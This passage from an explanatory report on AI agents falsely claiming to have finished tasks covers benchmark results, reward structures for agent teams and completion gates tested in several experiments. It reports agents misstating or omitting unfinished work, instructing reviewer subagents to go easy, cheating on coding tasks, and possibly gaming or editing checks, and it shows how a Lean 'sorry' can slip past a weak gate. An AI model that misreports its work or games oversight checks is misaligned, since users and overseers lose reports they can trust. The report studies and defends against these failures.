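OpenAI began training models on impossible tasks before it released the GPT-5.6 models. Smyth and colleagues didn't test o3, so they have no earlier rate for comparison. But even if o3 would have misled its user in every incomplete review, the rate would have fallen by only 6.4 points. The training may still have helped in other ways, for example by replacing some explicit false claims with omissions.

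One explanation is that the models learned too narrow a lesson. Every review in OverclaimBench could be completed, but the agents didn't read all the files. A model that has learned to report a missing image may not have learned to admit that it skipped 85 files. GPT-5's uneven results in Guo and colleagues' tests fit this explanation.

Safety training can be narrow in other ways. In a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Smyth and colleagues, a model learned to cheat in realistic coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training removed the misbehaviour in chat-like tests, but not in tests where the model worked as an agent.

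Anthropic's September system card reports fewer false completion claims from Claude Mythos 5.1 than from earlier models. In July, Anthropic had described Opus 5 as its most aligned model yet on the company's automated behaviour tests, but noted a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently despite being unsure. OverclaimBench partly supports that description, since Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports, though most of its incomplete reviews were still misleading.

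A lower overall rate of false claims can also be hard to interpret:

share of runs with a false claim = share of runs left unfinished × share of those falsely reported as finished

Suppose a new model leaves 10% of its tasks unfinished, compared with 40% for the old one, and both claim to have finished half of the tasks they left unfinished. False claims fall from 20% of runs to 5%, although the new model is no more honest about its failures. Users benefit from the drop, but if they respond by giving the model harder tasks, as people tend to, false claims may become more common again. Greenblatt makes a similar objection to comparing models on a fixed set of tasks, since the problem is usually worst near the limit of what a model can do.

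In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. Both forecasts allow for tasks getting harder as models improve. Greenblatt was more confident that agents would stop quitting early than that they would stop overselling their work, and expected similar problems to persist where even experts struggle to check the result. The GPT-5.6 results fit that expectation fairly well, since reports can stay misleading after a developer has trained for honesty, although the files in OverclaimBench are not especially hard to check.

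### Rewards shared by a team

All of these experiments involved single models, so any claim about how training would affect a team is an inference. The effect would depend on how the developer divides the reward among the agents.

Suppose a developer trains an orchestrator and a coder together and gives both the same reward for the final report, with d = 0.3 and h = 0.4 as before. The coder converts 31 files and claims to have converted 40. If the orchestrator checks the folder and nobody can convert the other nine, it faces the same choice as the single agent. An honest report gets both agents a reward of 0.4, and repeating the claim gets them 0.7 on average. Training would favour an orchestrator that repeats the claim, or one that never checks the folder.

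The result changes if the team can still fix the problem. An orchestrator that finds the gap and sends the coder back to fix it can turn an expected reward of 0.7 into a reliable 1. Shared rewards may therefore encourage checking when there is time for repairs and discourage it near a deadline.

The developer could also reward a separate checker for every false claim it catches. If the checker catches half of them and the final grader catches 30% of the rest, a false claim succeeds with probability

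(1 − 0.5) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.35

which is less than the 0.4 for an honest report. The coder would then do better to admit the gap, even though neither check is very good by itself. This assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both rely on the coder's report.

A shared reward would also make it harder to credit the right behaviour. In the web-browsing experiments, giving one score for 20 steps reinforced random clicks for a while. A team of nine agents may take hundreds of steps before it gets a score, and a subagent that skipped its checks will still get the full reward whenever the others do well enough.

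Agents trained individually could still bring their habits to a team. A subagent that has learned to write for a grader may write the same kind of report for an orchestrator. Greenblatt noticed that agents sometimes gave their reviewer subagents instructions that led to much gentler reviews, and tentatively attributed this to a general tendency, learned in training, to play down problems. If that is right, training affects both what an agent reports about its work and how carefully it lets other agents check that work.

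## Which changes to a team's design reduce false completion?

Developers can change how a run ends without retraining the model. The best-tested such change is a *completion gate*, a check outside the working agents that must pass before the harness records a run as successful. If an agent writes "all 40 files converted", that claim only triggers the check.

### The steps of a completion gate

For the team with 40 files, a gate could work like this:

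```
# The developer writes this before the team starts.
originals = the 40 original files

def find_problems():
    return every file in originals whose converted copy
           is missing, won't open, or has lost rows

repeat up to 3 times:
    let the team work until it claims to be done
        or its time runs out
    problems = find_problems()      # run by the harness
    if the check ran and found no problems:
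        end the run as "verified"
    send the list of problems to the team

end the run as "unverified"
```

The developer writes the condition before the work starts because an agent that writes it afterwards can fit it to its own output. With 31 good files in the folder, an agent might test only whether every file in the folder opens, and that test would pass. The gate above checks for every file on the list of originals, so it also detects the nine that never reached the folder.

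The harness checks the files directly and doesn't count anything an agent says as evidence. If the check crashes, the run doesn't pass. After three rejected attempts, the run ends and is marked "unverified" to warn the user that the result hasn't been confirmed.

In Huang and colleagues' notation, the gate now determines C. The run reports completion only when the check passes, so a false success can occur only if the check is wrong. A team can also use gates between its own tasks. If the harness ran this check before letting the coder mark the conversion "completed", the task of deleting the originals would stay blocked until the check passed.

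### Copying and deleting files on a live service

In *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski (2026) tested a gate of this kind on Onedata, a service that presents storage at several sites as one system. All the agents worked alone. One task was to copy a file to a particular site and confirm that it had arrived, and the other was to delete a file from every site. Changes take time to spread between sites, so the service can accept a request well before the file arrives.

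For the copying task, the file at the target site had to reach the right size within 30 seconds. A program outside the agent's session read the size every three seconds, and the agent never saw the readings. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Llama 3.3-70B, each did the task eight times.

Without a gate, the file missed the deadline in 23 of the 56 runs, and the agents reported success in 21 of those. They had nearly always looked at something first:

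| What the agent had checked | False reports |
|---|---|
| The target site, which showed that nothing had arrived | 6 |
| The transfer job, which the service had accepted | 5 |
| The copy, which did arrive but after the deadline | 5 |
| The total size of the folder, mistaken for the size of the file | 4 |
| Nothing | 1 |

A user who didn't care about the 30-second deadline wouldn't call the late copies false successes. (The paper's analysis of other deadlines counts only four late copies, so one of the five may be mislabelled.) But most of the agents had read the wrong signal or ignored the right one, so an instruction to "check before reporting" probably wouldn't have been enough.

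Orzechowski and colleagues then compared several rules for accepting a run, using the same recordings:

| Rule | Late or missing copies accepted (of 23) | Successful copies not accepted (of 33) | Failed deletions accepted (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reports success | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No call fails and the service looks healthy | 14 | 1 | 11 |
| A model reads the transcript and approves | 0 | 20 | 0 |
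| One reading of the service when the agent reports | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Repeated readings until the deadline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values in the last row are zero by definition, because the researchers used that rule to decide which runs had succeeded. The model that read transcripts avoided false successes by approving very little, and it approved none of the 40 successful deletions. A single reading worked well for copies but not for deletions, presumably because a file's path can disappear while a site still holds its contents.

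#### With the gate switched on

In new runs, the gate controlled whether the agent's report went out. If the agent hadn't made a valid request, the gate restarted it with the correct target; otherwise, the gate waited and kept reading. The limits were three cycles and 120 seconds. A missed deadline stayed on the record even if the file arrived later.

All 56 ordinary copying runs ended as verified, 29 of them after a failed first attempt. In another 56 runs, the researchers delayed the transfer by 35 seconds, which made the deadline impossible to meet. Of these, 53 ended as verified after recovery and three as unverified. Without the gate, agents facing the same delay had claimed success in 37 of 56 runs.

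Later readings found no problems with the accepted copies, but this is limited evidence that the copies were intact because the readings tested the same condition as the gate. A corrupted file of the right size would have passed both checks.

The kind of retry also mattered. Waiting alone would have completed at most 40 of the 56 ordinary copies, because some agents had never requested a transfer or had sent the file to the wrong place. Some models gave a site's display name where the service needed an internal identifier, and the service accepted the call but copied nothing.

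A simpler change is to tell the agent what counts as completion. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave some agents the exact target, the deadline and an instruction to keep checking until the copy succeeded or time ran out. Missed deadlines fell from 23 of 56 runs to 8. Agents without this information claimed success in all 23 of their failed runs, and agents with it did so in six of their eight. False claims therefore fell mostly because fewer runs failed, and an agent's report remained a poor guide to whether it had failed.

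### Retries without a check

Huang and colleagues tested checks and recovery separately, in 2,160 runs of three small systems. One system updated business records, another passed files between two consumers, and a third published maps. A script supplied the actions and faults, with no language model involved, and the "claim" was the status that the software recorded at the end. The experiment therefore tests the software around an agent and does not measure how often agents cause these faults.

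Each of the three systems had 12 scenarios, most with a planted fault. The researchers ran all 36 scenarios with ten sets of data and six versions of the software, for a total of 2,160 runs. The ten sets always gave the same outcome, so the results are based on only 36 distinct scenarios.

The *checks* tested the content, for example whether an update referred to the right record or whether a published map opened as a non-blank image. The *recovery controls* handled things like the order of steps, repeated events and retries. The table shows how many of the 12 scenarios ended in false success.

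| System | Neither | Checks only | Recovery only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business records | 8 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Shared files | 5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Maps | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| All 36 scenarios | 21 (58%) | 9 (25%) | 19 (53%) | 3 (8%) |

Recovery on its own made the map system worse. In two scenarios, a temporary publishing error came before a fault in the map itself. The simple version stopped at the publishing error without claiming success, while the version with recovery got past it, published an unusable map and recorded success. A version that only retried, up to six times, also had ten false successes.

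Checks alone prevented most false successes with maps but couldn't repair anything, so only one scenario ended with a correct map. With both checks and repair, eight scenarios ended with a correct map, and three more ended in a permitted stop.

The three remaining false successes all occurred because the system accepted wrong evidence. The map system, for instance, accepted a readable image made from the wrong source, which more retries couldn't have corrected. The researchers built the scenarios around faults that these mechanisms address, so the drop from 58% to 8% shows that the mechanisms work together as intended. It isn't an estimate of the drop to expect in real deployments.

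### How strict should a gate be?

A simple calculation shows why retries depend on the quality of the check. Suppose each attempt finishes the job with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the team always claims to have finished. The gate wrongly rejects 5% of finished work and wrongly passes a share f of unfinished work. Then, for each attempt,

P(accepted) = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4f = 0.57 + 0.4f

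P(unfinished, given accepted) = 0.4f / (0.57 + 0.4f)

If the gate passes 30% of unfinished work, about 17% of accepted results are false (0.12 / 0.69), and about 3% of runs are still unresolved after three attempts (0.31³). If it passes 5%, about 3% of accepted results are false (0.02 / 0.59), but about 7% of runs are still unresolved (0.41³).

These are the outcomes as shares of all runs:

| Gate | Attempts allowed | Finished and accepted | False success | Unverified |
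|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Passes 30% of unfinished work | 1 | 57% | 12% | 31% |
| Passes 30% of unfinished work | 3 | 80% | 17% | 3% |
| Passes 5% of unfinished work | 1 | 57% | 2% | 41% |
| Passes 5% of unfinished work | 3 | 90% | 3% | 7% |

The stricter gate leaves more runs unverified but also leads to more finished work, because the team gets another chance each time the gate catches an unfinished attempt. Runs average 1.6 attempts with the stricter gate and 1.4 with the weaker one. With the weaker gate, allowing two retries raises false successes from 12% of runs to 17%, since each retry is another chance for unfinished work to pass.

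The risk of false completion is greatest when the team can't do the job at all. In three attempts, the weaker gate would accept an impossible job 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³) and the stricter one 14% of the time (1 − 0.95³). In ten attempts, even the stricter gate would accept it 40% of the time. If a check makes random mistakes, a loop that runs until the check passes will eventually report success on any job.

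Retries help less in practice than they do in the table because real attempts aren't independent. An agent that has misread the task will probably misread it again. A fixed script also tends to judge the same error the same way every time, so it might reject a bad result on every attempt or pass it on the first. Telling the team why its work failed should help the team fix it, but also reveals what the gate tests.

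### What changed in ChatDev?

Developers can also have an agent approve the finished work. The MAST researchers tried two such changes in ChatDev and measured the results on 32 programming tasks. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* reports a gain of 9.4 percentage points from giving the chief executive agent the last say and 15.6 points from checking the program against the high-level objective. The paper's appendix shows that the changes were broader than the main text suggests.

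| Version of ChatDev | Successful programs (of 32) | Success rate | Success rate on HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Revised prompts | 11 | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Review loop | 13 | 40.6% | 91.5% |

(The counts are calculated from the rates. HumanEval is a set of short programming exercises, on which ChatDev had little room to improve.)

The 9.4-point gain came from revised prompts that gave the chief executive authority to end conversations. The prompts also redefined the other roles and told the tester to cover edge cases, not just superficial cases, so the gain can't be credited to the chief executive's authority alone. None of the published prompts forbids a subordinate to end a conversation, so that authority may have depended on the agents respecting the hierarchy.

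The 15.6 points came from a change in the order of work. ChatDev originally took each project through its phases once. In the new version, work could go back for revision, and the process ended only when the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied all the reviews, or when it reached a maximum number of rounds. This resembles a completion gate with limited retries, except that a member of the team does the checking. The appendix describes no separate step for comparing the program with the high-level objective.

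The gains of three and five programs are small, and much of them could be due to chance. The researchers also measured whether the programs worked, not how often the team falsely claimed that they did. With the review loop, 19 of the 32 programs still failed, so either the technology officer approved faulty programs or the loop often ran out of rounds.

Their test of a mathematics team was larger, with 200 problems and six repetitions. When only the verifier could end the conversation, accuracy hardly changed with GPT-4 (84.8% to 85.5%) but rose from 84.3% to 88.8% with GPT-4o. Keeping the original two agents and adding a verification section to the prompt worked at least as well, with 89.8% for GPT-4 and 89.0% for GPT-4o. Giving one agent sole control over stopping helps only if that agent checks well. The same applies to the safety lead that helped the sepsis teams.

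### Checks at each handover

A final gate finds an error late, after other agents may have built on it. *Meta-Agent* (Xu and Tai, 2026) describes a system that designs a team for each task and checks every agent's output before passing it on. When a check fails, the system decides where the error began. Suppose a coder writes "less than or equal to" where the task requires "less than". If the analyst's notes included the strict inequality, the coder tries again; otherwise, the analyst has to redo the notes. If the plan is wrong, the system redesigns that part of the team.

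Checking subagents' results at handovers would be useful against relayed claims, because retrying the orchestrator won't help if a subagent's report was false. But the published experiments don't show whether these checks reduce false completion. In one experiment, removing the checks on the agents' design before work began lowered the score on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, from 82.7 to 75.6. Xu and Tai cite this as evidence for checking intermediate results, but the experiment kept the handover checks and measured correct answers, not false completion.

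Putting a gate at every handover also makes wrongful rejections more likely. If each of ten gates independently rejects 5% of good work, a run in which every agent does its job still has about a 40% chance of at least one unnecessary retry (1 − 0.95¹⁰). A developer might reserve gates for handovers where a mistake would do serious damage or be irreversible, such as the one before the original files are deleted.

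### A thousand agents and one proof

Anthropic used a strict check on one of the largest agent teams yet described. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,000 agents with general tools and a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

*Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes how 1,000 agents reconstructed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic fixed 60 statements in advance, the theorem and 59 intermediate results, and counted each as proved only after Lean accepted the proof. One lead agent directed 999 helpers and set up its own database tables for plans, notes, subtasks and finished work, but recording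 a proof as finished was not enough to make it count.

After 27 minutes the team had proved three statements. The helpers judged 47 others too hard for the time they had, so the lead set those aside and sent almost everyone to the remaining ten. Those took about 70 minutes, and the team then returned to the 47. One of the hardest parts was a result called Langlands–Tunnell, which an agent had given less than a 1% chance of completion. About 750 helpers split it into 2,418 subtasks and finished it in the 29th hour. The whole proof passed Lean's check 18 minutes later.

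The helpers' pessimism did no harm, because a postponed statement stayed open until someone proved it. A false claim about a subtask could only have wasted time. It could not have produced a false theorem, because the final proof had to pass as a whole.

Even here, the condition needs care. Lean lets authors write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, so this false statement compiles with only a warning:

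```
theorem all_converted : 31 = 40 := by sorry
```

A gate that tested only whether a Lean file compiled would miss placeholders in the proof and any axiom an author had added that assumes the result. Anthropic reports that an earlier proof of the theorem, which a smaller team completed in August, contained no placeholders and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Both of Anthropic's teams used Lean, so comparing them can't show how much Lean's check contributed. The check was reliable because the 60 statements specified exactly what the agents had to prove, and few other tasks offer a check as reliable.

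### Where gates fall short

No program can test whether a team has finished a task such as "write a useful report on the market for electric vans". A developer can still automate some checks, such as whether every requested section exists and every link opens, and have a person judge the rest. The final status should list the parts the program checked, or readers may assume the whole report passed when only its links were tested.

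Having a model write the conditions may help with routine work. Orzechowski and colleagues had a model turn 112 requests into conditions, and the model's conditions matched the operator's every time. But all the requests followed one of two templates, and the researchers treat free-form requests as a separate problem. Where no usable condition exists, a developer can let the user see the result, as telecom customers could, or use a trained detector to choose runs for review. Changes to training might also make agents report more honestly.

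A condition can also be precise but miss the real aim. The gate for the 40 files would accept a converted file with the right number of rows but the wrong values. A gate for a review of 240 proofs could require the team to open every file, but agents on OverclaimBench sometimes opened every file without reading all the contents. Agents might also learn to satisfy a gate without doing the work, especially if they can read or edit it. The Onedata experiment excluded deliberate evasion, so its results don't show how well a gate would withstand it.

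Overhead depends mostly on the task. On Onedata, the gate added between 5% and 17% to the bills for the two Claude models whose costs the researchers could measure, and monitoring 100 tasks at once used about a third of one processor core. But reading a file's size takes unusually little computation. In Huang and colleagues' systems, the full set of controls at least doubled the number of operations in runs where nothing went wrong.

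A gate can send an agent back to work, but it doesn't remove whatever made the agent stop. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks early as it approached its context limit. A gate might have repeatedly returned the work to an agent that still had no room to finish it. Anthropic instead changed the harness to reset the context. The company also warns that such fixes assume weaknesses that models may lose as they improve.
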